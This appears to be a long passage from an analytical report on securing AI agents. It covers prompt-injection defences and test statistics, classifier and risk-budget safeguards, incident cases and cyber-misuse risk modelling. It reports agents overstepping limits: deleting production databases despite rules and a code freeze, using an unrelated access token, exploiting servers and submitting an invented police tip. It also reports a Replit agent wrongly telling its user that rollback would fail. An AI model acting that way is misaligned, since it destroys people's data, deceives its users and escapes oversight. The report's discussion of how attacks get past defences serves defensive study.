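Suppose a user asks an agent to find the notes from a meeting and send a summary to a colleague. In CaMeL, a planning model receives only this request and a description of the available tools. It writes a short program that fetches the notes, has them summarised and sends the summary. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. A second model summarises the notes but has no tools, and the planning model never receives the notes. An instruction hidden in them can distort the summary, but it can't add a step that sends the notes to someone else.

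The attacker can still corrupt the data. If the invoice agent's program takes the bank details from the invoice and pays that account, a forged invoice can send the money to the attacker without changing the program. CaMeL therefore labels every value with its origin and who may read it. Before each tool call, it checks the labels against a rule and allows or blocks the call.

*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of such a rule, under which the agent may send money only if neither the recipient nor the amount comes from untrusted text. An agent that reads the amount from the invoice couldn't pay any invoices under this rule. The company would have to take the amount from its own order and the account from its own supplier register, and use the invoice only to identify the order. This would stop a forged invoice from redirecting a payment if attackers can't alter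 the register.

CaMeL checks its rules one action at a time, so a plan that breaks a rule at the last step fails only after all the earlier steps have run. Nikolaou and colleagues also check the whole program before it starts. Their system maps all the paths the program could take and returns any that break a rule to the planning model, which can then write a better program.

### The cost in completed tasks

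Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on 112 industrial maintenance tasks in which a main agent delegates work to specialised ones. Across five models, CaMeL reduced the share of tasks completed by 21.6 percentage points on average. The reduction was 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Stronger models' completion rates probably fall less because these models write better plans.

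Most failures occurred because the planning model has to write the program before any data has been read. An ordinary agent can add a step when it finds something unexpected, whereas CaMeL can only follow paths already in the program. In several cases, a specialised agent could not find data for the requested period, so it returned data for a nearby period and the program continued with the wrong data. A company that adopts such a design may therefore have fewer successful attacks but more routine errors.

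The attack results come from a different set of tasks, covering office work, banking, messaging and travel. CaMeL reduced the average success rate of attacks from 12.9% to 0.2%. If one task in a thousand contained an attack, and both results applied to the same work, CaMeL would prevent about 0.13 successful attacks per thousand tasks and leave 216 more tasks undone. It would reduce expected losses only if a successful attack caused more than about 1,700 times the loss of an unfinished task. That may well be true for an agent that can move millions of dollars, but not for one that sorts newsletters.

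The remaining successful attacks all occurred when one agent passed outside text to another, which treated it as an instruction. Peters-Gill and colleagues' extension, multi-CaMeL, also keeps instructions and data apart when text passes between agents. With it, none of the 949 attempts against each of the five models succeeded, but the task completion rate fell by a further 3.2 points.

All 949 attacks on GPT-5.5 also failed when it ran without CaMeL. The 95% confidence interval for the attack success rate is 0% to 0.4% in both cases, but Multi-CaMeL's design gives a reason to expect that new attacks of the same kind will fail too, as long as the software enforces the separation correctly. The result without CaMeL shows only that these particular attacks failed, and the paper warns against reading it as general robustness.

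CaMeL is harder to apply to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planning model write a program with branches for what might appear on the screen. The average program had about 40 branches, compared with four for tasks that use ordinary software tools. The design retained up to 57% of a frontier model's performance when it had five attempts per task and any success counted, and 28% with one attempt. It used 1.88 times as many tokens (the units of text that determine the price).

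In this version, an attacker can still use misleading content on the screen to steer the program onto a harmful path that the plan already contains. Foerster and colleagues tried two cross-checks, and neither reliably prevented this.

### No successes in 720 attempts

Claude Code's auto mode mainly relies on detection. A probe scans web pages, files and tool results for planted instructions and adds a warning when it finds something suspicious. The classifier then checks each action against the user's request.

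In July 2026, Trajectory Labs, commissioned by Anthropic, tested how well this works. It ran 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen, 10 times each. A successful attack would have caused irreversible harm in real use, such as fraud or the theft of sensitive data. The test also covered GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, which has its own automatic review mode. The counts below were calculated from the published percentages.

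| | With automatic review | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | 0% (0 of 720 for each) | 0.09% on average (about 2 of 2,160) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.83% (42 of 720) | 19.03% (137 of 720) |

The results provide a good deal of information about the models but almost none about what auto mode adds. The Claude models resisted nearly all the attacks without auto mode, so only about two successful attacks were left for it to prevent. Even if auto mode had no effect, there would be a one-in-four chance that both successful attacks occurred in the runs without it. OpenAI's review mode had far more successful attacks to prevent, and it cut them by 69%.

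The comparison between the two companies has some weaknesses. Trajectory Labs used its own software to connect both agents to a browser, so the test left out safeguards in the companies' browser extensions. OpenAI had also released a new version of its review mode shortly before Anthropic published the results. These weaknesses probably don't explain all of the difference, which is large, but a customer choosing between current versions would need a new test.

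No successes in 720 independent attempts gives a 95% upper bound of 0.4% on the success rate, by the calculation used for Utah's prescriptions. But the 720 runs may not be independent, because each planted text appears in ten of them. If a text that fails once always fails, the runs provide only as much evidence as 72 independent ones, and the bound rises to 4.1%. An appropriate bound is probably between the two. If the correlation between runs of the same scenario were 0.5, the 720 runs would be equivalent to about 131 independent ones, and the bound would be 2.3%.

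Testing three models does not solve this, because all three faced the same 72 scenarios. More runs of each scenario would not help much either. To get a bound of 0.4% without assuming that the runs are independent, Trajectory Labs would need 720 different scenarios.

A bound of 0.4% may sound reassuring, but attackers can try many times. The table shows the chance of at least one success if the attempts are independent:

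| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| 0.4% | 4% | 33% | 98% |
| 4.1% | 34% | 98% | Nearly 100% |

All three rates are compatible with the Trajectory Labs result. At 0.01%, 720 independent attempts would produce no successes 93% of the time. So the test cannot distinguish a system that would probably withstand a thousand attempts from one that would almost certainly fail.

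An operator can make repetition harder by blocking a sender after several suspicious messages. If each attempt has a 0.4% chance of success, stopping an attacker after ten attempts limits the overall chance to about 4%. This works for one company with one invoice agent, but it doesn't protect the customers of a popular agent as a group, because an attacker can send a single message to each of 1,000 users and expect about four successes.

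### Attackers who choose and adapt

An average over scenarios gives equal weight to easy and difficult attacks, but an attacker will use whichever works best. Even if all ten runs of a scenario fail, the success rate in that scenario could still be as high as 26%. For GPT-5.6 Sol with automatic review, the 42 successes could in principle all have come from five scenarios. In that case, an attacker who found those five would succeed 84% of the time, compared with the average of 5.83%. Anthropic reports that the OpenAI model was more vulnerable in browser tasks, so success rates do vary, but Anthropic does not publish results for each scenario.

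Attackers can also study a defence and revise their text until it gets past the defence. Trajectory Labs used attacks optimised against an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, so the attacks weren't designed for any of the models tested. This made conditions similar for all the models, but it also made the attacks easier to withstand than those of someone who can practise on the current product.

A public competition gives a better idea of what attackers can achieve when they see the results of their attempts and try again. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each model, successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts,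 with no sign that participants were running out of attacks that worked.

These models are older than the ones Trajectory Labs tested. The participants also had advantages that a real attacker may lack, since they could see the agent's earlier conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause. But an attack counted as successful only if it also left no sign in the agent's final answer to the user. Concealment can increase the loss, because a user who notices nothing has no reason to stop a payment or change a password.

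Dziemian and colleagues also point to research in which adaptive attacks easily defeated defences with a reported attack success rate of zero. According to *Claude Code can be hijacked by a web page* (Constantin, 2026), a researcher had shown by September 2026 that an attack outside the Trajectory Labs scenarios worked against Claude Code.

### Testing again after a repair

Apollo Research's test of auto mode came closer to a contest between attacker and defender. Apollo inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions and gave Anthropic a set that the classifier had missed. Anthropic strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the environment, such as whether a code repository is public. Apollo then tested it on a second set of attacks, which Anthropic never saw.

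A test on unseen attacks is necessary because a developer can easily block the examples it has been given without improving the defence against others. On the second set, the classifier caught about half the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. The fall in the miss rate from 12% to 7%, mentioned earlier, covers both sets.

The 7% is probably slightly too low, since it includes attacks that Anthropic had used to strengthen the classifier. If the classifier also missed 12% of the unseen set at the start, then half of those misses remained and 2% of the other 88% became new misses, for a total of about 8%. Anthropic does not say how many attacks the sets contained, so readers cannot calculate a confidence interval.

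The test still gives good evidence that the repair works on similar attacks by the same team, but it does not measure how well the stronger classifier resists someone who studies it for new weaknesses. To measure that, Apollo would have to spend another two weeks attacking the new version, and how much work its first success took would be more informative than the miss rate on a fixed set of attacks.

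Multiplying the 0.09% success rate against unguarded Claude models by the classifier's 7% miss rate gives about six successes per 100,000 attempts, assuming the two safeguards fail independently. They probably don't, because an attacker who knows about both will look for attacks that get past both. The 0.09% figure is also based on just two successful attacks.

### A shared budget for risky actions

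None of the success rates so far measure how much damage the attacks do. *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (Pan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) proposes a defence, TAS, meant to focus on rare, severe failures. TAS gives each action a risk score and sets a limit for the whole task rather than for each action.

The agent starts a task with a budget of 20 points, and every action uses some of it. Before an action goes ahead, TAS generates 200 versions of what the action might produce and scores each one. It then takes a weighted average of the 11 highest scores, roughly the worst 5%. If this average fits within the remaining budget, the action proceeds. Otherwise, TAS returns to the state before the action and has the agent try something else. After three failed retries, it ends the task with a safe standard reply.

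Suppose an irreversible action scores 13 points in every version. With a budget of 20, the agent can do it once, but TAS will reject a second one because only seven points remain. A check that applied the same limit to each action separately would allow both. The shared budget can therefore stop an attack that spreads the damage over several steps, although a long, legitimate task may also run out of points.

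The average of the worst scores is a form of expected shortfall. TAS gives higher scores more weight, but with the published settings the weights differ by only about 5% across the 11 scores, so the result is almost the same as ordinary expected shortfall at 95%. Yet Pan and colleagues report that removing the weights raised the success rate of direct attacks from 45% to 62.5%. Such a small change in the formula should not have such a large effect, which suggests that the two versions differed in some other way or that the results vary a lot between runs.

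Using the tail of the sampled scores rather than their average seemed to matter. When Pan and colleagues used the average, direct attacks succeeded 79% of the time, about as often as with no defence. Most versions of a dangerous action look harmless, so the average stays low and the action passes.

Pan and colleagues tested TAS on four main models, of which the newest, GPT-5.2, is now well behind the frontier. These are the average success rates on a benchmark called Agent Security Bench:

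| | No defence | TAS |
|---|---|---|
| Direct attacks, in the user's request | 76.9% | 45.2% |
| Indirect attacks, in material the agent reads | 48.6% | 29.7% |
| Tasks completed when there is no attack | 61.8% | 63.6% |

TAS reduced successful attacks by about 40% without reducing the number of tasks completed, but it took 2.34 times as much computation. An attacker who can try repeatedly would easily get past a defence that fails 30% of the time.

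The success rate also depends heavily on the attacks in the test. Without any defence, indirect attacks on GPT-5.2 succeeded 63% of the time on this benchmark and 7% on another, AgentDojo. TAS reduced the AgentDojo rate to 1.4%. Judged only on AgentDojo, both the model and the defence would look much stronger than they do on this benchmark.

Pan and colleagues report that TAS, tested with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, has a miss rate of 3.9% and a false alarm rate of 36.7%. But the false alarm rate equals the share of tasks that the agent did not complete, and it is 43.3% for the agent with no defence, which cannot raise a false alarm. The reported rate therefore appears to measure incomplete tasks rather than false alarms, and the number of harmless actions that TAS blocks remains unknown.

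### Why a risk score is not a loss

TAS's points do not correspond to money or any other measure of harm. Pan and colleagues set the scoring rules by hand. An action starts with 0.5, 2, 6 or 12 points depending on its risk class, and the rules multiply this by 2.2 if it is irreversible and by 1.8 if it involves someone outside the organisation. The rules do not use the amount of a payment, so a transfer of $50 and one of $5 million can get the same number of points. A second AI model then adjusts the score and might account for the difference, but its scale has a maximum, so it cannot keep rising as losses grow.

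TAS also limits the worst 5% of the scores that one action might receive, whereas the tail that matters to a company is the worst 1% of years. An outcome with a probability of one in 1,000 has an 82% chance of not appearing among the 200 samples. The outcome that occurs can also exceed the budget, because its score can be higher than the average of the worst ones.

The scoring itself is open to attack. When Pan and colleagues changed 10% of the scores at random, the success rate of direct attacks rose only from 45.2% to 45.6%, which shows that TAS tolerates accidental errors. But an attacker would try to cause errors in one direction by making a harmful action look harmless to the model that scores it. Averaging over many samples gives little protection if that model makes the same mistake in all of them.

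A company could check whether higher scores go with larger losses by recording what actions with different scores eventually cost it. A few months of records might be enough for common mistakes, such as duplicate payments, but there would probably be no records to compare for the $10 million theft.

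## Limiting the damage when an AI agent deletes production data

Permission prompts, classifiers and restricted plans are meant to stop harmful commands before they run, but each misses some. When a harmful command runs, the loss depends on how much it can reach and how fast the company can undo the damage.

On Friday, April 24, 2026, a coding agent took nine seconds to delete the production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental firms use for bookings, payments and vehicle records. A production database is the live one that customers depend on, rather than a copy for testing. The founder, Jer Crane, wrote the best-known account of the deletion before the company got its data back.

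### What PocketOS lost and got back

According to Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the agent was the coding tool Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine job in the test environment when a credential didn't match, and it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway. To do this it needed an access token, a string of characters that authorises requests to a service, and it found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains, but it also allowed every other action, including deletion. Railway's programming interface carried out the request without requiring confirmation.

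The agent's written rules forbade destructive commands that the user hadn't requested. The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment. A model's explanation of its own action is weak evidence of the cause, but the rules didn't prevent the deletion.

More than 30 hours later, PocketOS was running on a three-month-old backup. Railway kept a volume's ordinary backups in the volume itself, so deleting the volume deleted them too. When renters arrived to collect cars on Saturday morning, the rental firms had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping customers rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

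Crane and Railway both confirmed that the data was recovered on Sunday, according to Leib (2026) in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*. In Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes that the customer recovered everything and that Railway also kept off-site copies for disasters such as a data centre failure. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) also describes the recovery as apparently complete. The lasting loss of data was therefore close to zero, although some later retellings leave out the recovery.

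Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, said the restore took 30 minutes once he and Crane were in touch. But Crane had publicly alerted Cooper within ten minutes of the deletion, and the data was missing for about two days. Nearly all of that time passed before the successful restore began.

Neither company's account includes a financial estimate of what the outage cost. PocketOS and its customers spent a weekend on emergency work, and Crane expected to spend weeks matching billing records to accounts that no longer existed. The recovery should have made much of that matching unnecessary, but someone probably still had to merge the weekend's new bookings with the recovered ones.

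### The Replit deletion of July 2025

Nine months earlier, Jason Lemkin, who runs the software business community SaaStr, was building an app with Replit, a service whose AI agent writes and runs software. He had ordered a code freeze, meaning that nothing should change. The agent still deleted his database, which held records of 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies, according to WorkOS's *Your agent's permission model stops at your home folder* (2026).

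The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback wouldn't work, Fortune (2025) reported. The rollback did work, Lemkin wrote in a post that LatestLY reproduced. The app was a demonstration, but the data was real, and Lemkin estimated the loss at about 100 hours of work, according to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*.

Replit had been using one database for previews, testing and production. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that development and production would automatically get separate databases. Replit also improved its rollback system and added a planning-only mode, in which the agent can discuss changes without making them. It already had backups, and Masad said one click could restore a whole project from them, The Stack reported. Lemkin had difficulty because the agent gave him wrong information about the backups.

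PocketOS already had the separation that Replit lacked, but the agent found a token that worked on both sides. In both cases, the owner believed for a time that recent data was gone, although a usable copy existed.

### What each measure changes

Some of the usual remedies make deletion less likely, while others act only after it has happened:

| Measure | Chance of deletion | Data lost | Time to recover |
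|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow tokens | Lower | Less, if the token reaches fewer systems | Little change |
| Separate test and production systems | Lower for mistakes in test work | No change once production is hit | No change |
| Delayed deletion | Attempts unchanged | None, if someone notices in time | Minutes |
| Backups the agent cannot reach | No change | Only changes since the last backup | Usually hours |
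| Restore drills | No change | Less, if they expose a bad backup in time | Shorter |

Crane complained that every Railway token had full power over the account. Abdelwahab replied that Railway offered narrower ones, including tokens for a single project or environment, but conceded that the page for creating them didn't make the choice obvious. A token for the test environment alone would have prevented this deletion. But none of the tokens Abdelwahab lists is limited to one kind of action, so if Crane needed to manage domains in production, even the narrowest might have been able to delete the production volume.

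Narrow permissions also limit how much a mistake can destroy. WorkOS describes a case from November 2025 in which a user asked Google's Antigravity agent to clear a project's cache, and the agent aimed the delete command at the entire drive. If the agent had only had access to the project folder, it could not have deleted anything outside it.

**Separate systems.** Keeping test and production systems separate protects production from errors in test work, provided that the agent cannot reach any production credentials. It does not help when the agent's job is to change production, for example by updating the structure of a live database. Someone has to make such changes eventually, so separation usually needs to be combined with one of the remaining measures.

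**Delayed deletion** hides data at once but erases it only after a waiting period. Railway's website already gave users 48 hours to undo a deletion, but the older API that the agent used erased volumes immediately. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to that API, and it now delays the deletion of backups too.

The delay works only if someone notices the deletion in time. Crane noticed within minutes, but if an agent deletes a rarely used archive on a Friday evening, a 48-hour delay ends before anyone is back at work. Extending it to a week would add little to storage costs. The agent's token must also not allow it to shorten the delay.

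The delay also doesn't cover every way of destroying data. In a thread on Railway's forum, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer who had run a command that deletes tables inside the database asked for the same rescue as PocketOS. Someone replied that the two situations were very different, because PocketOS's agent had deleted the volume through Railway's own system, where Railway keeps safeguards. A hosting company can delay a request to delete a disk, but at the disk level it can't tell a deleted table from any other change.

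**Backups the agent cannot delete.** Storing a backup in another building doesn't protect it if the agent's token can delete it. Backups also restore only data. They can't recall emails the agent has sent or reverse refunds it has issued, so a company needs other limits on those actions, such as a cap on payments.

In a **restore drill**, staff practice recovering a system from its backups. This makes them faster in a real emergency, and they learn which copies exist and who can access them. PocketOS ran on three-month-old data because it lacked that information.

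### Three backups compared

Take an invented company that prices a deletion by the data it has to recreate and the time its service is down:

Loss = $500 × hours of lost data + $2,000 × hours of downtime

Restoring any backup takes six hours. Restoring from a three-month-old backup loses 90 days of data, or 2,160 hours. Restoring from a daily backup loses between zero and 24 hours, or 12 on average. In a third arrangement, the daily backup can be accessed with the same credentials as the database, and the only other copy is an export from three months ago.

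| | Data lost | Downtime | Loss per deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup three months old | 2,160 hours | 6 hours | $1,092,000 |
| Daily backup, separate credentials | 12 hours | 6 hours | $18,000 |
| Daily backup, same credentials, backup survives | 12 hours | 6 hours | $18,000 |
| Daily backup, same credentials, agent deletes both | 2,160 hours | 6 hours | $1,092,000 |

The last row shows a common-cause failure, in which one event defeats both a system and its safeguard. Suppose the agent deletes the database in one year out of 100, and one backup in 100 is unusable for an unrelated reason. The company would lose both in one year out of 10,000. But if the command that deletes the database also deletes the backup, the company would lose both in one year out of 100. A backup on another disk would still help after an ordinary disk failure, so it can work for years and then fail the first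 time an agent deletes the database.

An agent may not delete the backup every time. If s is the share of deletions that also destroy it, the average loss per deletion with shared credentials is

$18,000 + s × $1,074,000

At s = 10%, the loss without separate credentials is $125,400, about seven times the loss with them. It would therefore be a mistake to spend money on more frequent backups before separating the credentials. Backing up hourly instead of daily would save the company an average of $5,750 per deletion, whereas separating the credentials would save $107,400 even at s = 10%.

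Late detection can also leave a company without a clean backup. If an agent corrupts records and no one notices until the eighth day, a company that keeps only seven daily backups will have the error in all of them.

The fixed prices are the crudest part of this example. Losing an hour of old bookings may cost little because the rentals are over and the payment company has a record, while an hour of downtime may cost a rental firm far more on a Saturday morning than at night. Delay adds to the loss whatever the prices, though. If this company had a good daily backup but took two days to get its data back, as PocketOS did, its loss would rise from $18,000 to $102,000.

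### Why public incidents give no frequency

Estimating a yearly expected loss requires knowing roughly how often agents delete databases, which the comparison so far did not. News reports can't provide that estimate. Crane's post drew more than 6.8 million views, but a company that restores its data in ten minutes has little reason to publish anything, and one that loses a customer's data may prefer not to. Nobody knows how many companies give agents access to production systems, either.

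Suppose the two deletions above were the only ones made public in a year. The true total would be four if one deletion in two becomes public, and 400 if one in 200 does. If between 10,000 and a million companies were exposed, the yearly chance of a deletion per company could be anywhere from four in a million to 4%. These figures are invented, but no published count would narrow the range much, nor would a third or fourth incident.

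Calculating an incident rate requires counting the cases where nothing went wrong as well. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) provides both counts. The company searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to outside systems, a rate of about one in 47,000. A fourth incident later turned up in transcripts the search had missed. A wider search of 481 million transcripts found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe, a rate of about one in 120 million.

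The rates differ so much because most of the larger set showed no sign of internet access. All four incidents occurred in tests from one outside partner, where a configuration error had connected the model to the internet. A company can likewise estimate its own risk better by counting the sessions in which an agent could have reached production. Delayed deletion helps with this estimate because every cancelled deletion leaves a record of a near miss. A company can learn far more about its exposure from 20 such records a year than from the news.

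The size of the loss is much easier to estimate than its frequency, because a company can stage the event on a full copy of the system, including the backups and their permissions. The company deletes everything in the copy that the agent's credentials can reach, then has the staff on duty restore it. It records the age of the recovered data and the hours until the service works again. A drill that only switches off a disk would give the same results whether the backups share the agent's credentials or have separate ones.

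Even a few drills are informative, because each one measures a loss. If five restores take 3, 4, 4, 6 and 13 hours, the average is six hours, and the company should find out why one took 13. Five drills are too few to show that restores nearly always work, because even if all five succeed, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 45%. Automatic weekly restores would bring that bound below 6% within a year, if all succeeded. Drills also tend to happen on weekday mornings with the right people present, so a company should hold at least one on a weekend without warning.

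### Removing the exposure

A company can restore its own database but not someone else's website. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) describes Claude exploiting a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting real forms, and bypassing restrictions on data. Some of the websites involved belonged to American federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal.

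In one test, an unreleased model submitted a real government form after its practice copy failed to load or the model closed it by accident, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. The practice copy was on a separate test system, but the model could still reach the live one. In another case, Claude Haiku 4.5 invented a witness's tip about a homicide and sent it to the Philadelphia police on July 18. The police system marked it as spam. Anthropic didn't discover the submission until September 28, long after even a 48-hour undo period would have expired.

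Anthropic had already cut off live internet access for some high-risk and cybersecurity evaluations, and it then extended the cutoff to all its internal evaluations. In the terms used for coding agents, this reduces N, the number of actions that can do harm, to zero for that activity. The benefit depends on the cutoff working, not on how many bad actions a classifier catches. The four earlier incidents all happened in tests that were supposed to be offline.

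Anthropic intends to keep the measure until it has confirmed that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. When the company tested the new controls on the reported cases, they blocked all of them. This check is necessary but weak, because controls, like classifiers, need to be tested on cases their developer hasn't seen.

Cutting off internet access during evaluations gives Anthropic less information. Public benchmarks for web search normally run on the live internet, so the company dropped some evaluations and moved others offline. This makes it harder to compare its models with other developers' models. A saved copy of the web also can't reproduce every broken form, changed page or badly protected token, and several of the reported problems began with faults like these. Anthropic could build such faults into its offline tests, but only the ones it knows about or can think of.

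Anthropic announced no change to web access in its customer products, so customers' agents will still use live websites while the company's own evaluations do not. Some new kinds of misbehaviour may therefore first appear in customers' work. A business that bars its agent from production makes a similar trade-off. It avoids the nine-second deletion, but an engineer has to make each live change by hand, and engineers also sometimes delete databases.

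## Estimating safeguards against AI-assisted cyberattacks from expert models

The measures discussed so far protect an organization that uses AI in its own work. AI developers also try to stop people from using their models to attack others. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a criminal with limited technical skills who used an AI coding agent to extort 17 organizations within a month.

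A developer can train its model to refuse requests for help with cyberattacks, close suspicious accounts, admit only approved customers, or leave attack techniques out of the training data. Measuring how much damage these safeguards prevent is much harder, because nobody can randomly assign criminals to a protected or an unprotected AI model, and many victims never report an attack. The available estimates therefore come from risk models, in which experts estimate the quantities that nobody has measured.

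### SaferAI's six steps

SaferAI, a research organization that works on AI risk management, published one of the first attempts in December 2025. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) explains the method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies it to nine kinds of attack.

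The first step is to choose scenarios, each combining a type of attacker, a target and a method. SaferAI's categories allow 560 combinations, which the team cut to nine with help from four cybersecurity experts. The attackers in these nine scenarios range from amateurs who send phishing emails (messages that trick people into giving up money or passwords) to spies working for a leading cyber power.

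The second step breaks each scenario into four factors:

yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

An attack usually consists of several steps that must all work, so its chance of success is itself a product of the chances of each step. In a ransomware attack, for example, criminals get into a network, gain administrator rights, copy the files, encrypt them and demand payment. SaferAI takes its list of steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics.

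In the third step, the team estimates every factor for a world without AI, using surveys, police reports and past cases. For ransomware attacks on small businesses, it assumes 10 criminal groups that each make 200 attempts a year, a 6.4% chance of success and about $0.8 million of damage per success, most of it the cost of recovery rather than the ransom. Multiplying these gives expected damage of $102 million a year. Outside experts review these baselines. To test whether the reviews caught errors, SaferAI secretly falsified three of the 12 probabilities it sent to one reviewer, who objected to all three.

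The fourth step links each factor to a test of AI ability. SaferAI used two benchmarks, Cybench, with 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, with 40 real software flaws. Some of the links are weak. For instance, the estimated chance that a victim pays the ransom depends on the Cybench score because Cybench includes cryptography puzzles and criminals use cryptography to lock files.

In the fifth step, experts estimate how each factor would change if attackers had an AI model that could solve the benchmark's tasks up to a given difficulty. SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. They gave a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence that the truth lay between those two values. After a group discussion, they revised their answers. The small-business ransomware scenario required 50 estimates from each expert. For the other eight scenarios,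 SaferAI had the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer as five invented experts, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values.

The sixth step combines the estimates using Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws a random value for each factor from an expert's range, multiplies the values, and repeats this many thousands of times. This produces a distribution of possible yearly damage.

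### What the nine models found

In seven of the nine scenarios, access to the best AI of late 2025 increased expected damage. The largest relative increase was for amateur phishing, where AI can research victims and write personal messages. AI that could solve every task in both benchmarks increased damage further. No single factor explained the increases across scenarios, and the number of attempts per attacker was never the main one.

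Expected damage fell in the other two scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts reasoned that AI tools could mislead skilled attackers and slow them down. But Murray and colleagues also identify a statistical cause. The simulated experts often gave narrower ranges than the baseline had, and the width of a range affects its mean. For a quantity with lowest value a, most likely value m and highest value b, SaferAI uses

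mean = (a + 4m + b) / 6

Suppose the baseline number of attackers is most likely 10 but could be anything from 5 to 70, with a mean of 19. If an estimator keeps 10 as the most likely number but narrows the range to between 8 and 14, the mean drops to about 10 and expected damage almost halves, even though nobody has suggested that AI deters attackers. A useless safeguard could appear to work for the same reason, so anyone comparing estimates with and without a safeguard should check whether the best guesses changed or only the ranges.

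The simulated experts' figures for small-business ransomware show how wide the results are. The ranges run from the 5th to the 95th percentile:

| | No AI | Best AI of late 2025 | AI that solves both benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 | 12 (4–58) | 18 (5–64) |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 215 (71–588) | 250 (72–712) |
| Chance of success | 6.4% | 1.6% (0.4–15%) | 4.4% (1.3–18%) |
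| Yearly damage | $102 million | $103 million ($9 million–$1.7 billion) | $196 million ($30 million–$2.9 billion) |

The 6.4% chance of success at baseline and the 1.6% chance with AI are not comparable because they are calculated differently. The baseline multiplies the best guesses for each step, while the AI columns give the most common result of the simulation. Multiplying the most likely values for each step with late-2025 AI gives about 11%. The simulation's most common result is much lower because some steps could go far worse than expected, and one low value lowers the whole product.

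The highest estimate of damage for late-2025 AI is about 200 times the lowest, but this range covers only uncertainty about the average year. The $1.7 billion is what an average year would cost if the pessimistic estimates were right, not the cost of a one-in-20 bad year. This means readers can't calculate value at risk or expected shortfall from the distribution. Murray and colleagues recommend modelling extreme losses separately.

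Human experts and five experts simulated by one AI model both estimated this scenario. Their probabilities were close, differing by 6% on average and never by more than 15%. For quantities, such as the number of attackers, the simulated experts' figures were up to 70% lower. Multiplying the estimates together compounds these differences, so the humans' estimate of the total increase in damage was in some cases more than ten times as large. The humans also disagreed more with each other, which may better reflect the real uncertainty, since the simulated experts share one model's blind spots. But the humans made mistakes too. One gave the same answer for every level of AI ability, and another gave a figure that was a third of the baseline, apparently without noticing.

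### Adding a safeguard to the model

None of the nine models includes a safeguard. SaferAI assumed that attackers have full use of the AI model, because determined people could still get around the protections on even the most advanced AI models. However, the nine models' structure makes it easy to add a safeguard, as a hypothetical attack shows.

The attack has four steps, each with a 50% chance of success, and all four must work. Criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, and each successful attack causes $1 million of damage. An AI model raises the chance of success at one step, say writing the malicious software, to 90%. The developer adds a safeguard that blocks most requests for such software, which lowers the chance to 60%.

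| | Chance that the attack succeeds | Expected yearly damage |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 6.25% | $62.5 million |
| AI without the safeguard | 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 11.25% | $112.5 million |
| AI with the safeguard | 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 7.5% | $75 million |

AI adds $50 million of expected damage, and the safeguard removes three quarters of that, or $37.5 million. This reduces total expected damage by only a third, because most of the damage would happen without AI. A developer would probably quote the three-quarters reduction. Someone deciding how much to spend on the safeguard needs the dollar amount.

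The number of attempts and the damage per success cancel out of the share removed, which depends only on the success rates of the step that the safeguard affects:

share of added damage removed = (0.9 − 0.6) / (0.9 − 0.5) = 75%

This helps when experts disagree widely about quantities, as SaferAI's did. If the true number of attempts were ten times higher, the safeguard would save $375 million instead of $37.5 million, but the share would still be three quarters. Such a risk model can therefore support a claim about the share more firmly than a claim about the dollars saved.

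Murray and colleagues suggest another way to include a safeguard, which is to add a factor for the probability that an attacker gets unrestricted access to the AI model. In the invented case, a safeguard that one in four attackers can get around also leaves $75 million of expected damage, if those attackers are typical. If they are the most skilled quarter and account for half of the added damage, the safeguard removes only the other half.

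### Attackers who switch to another model

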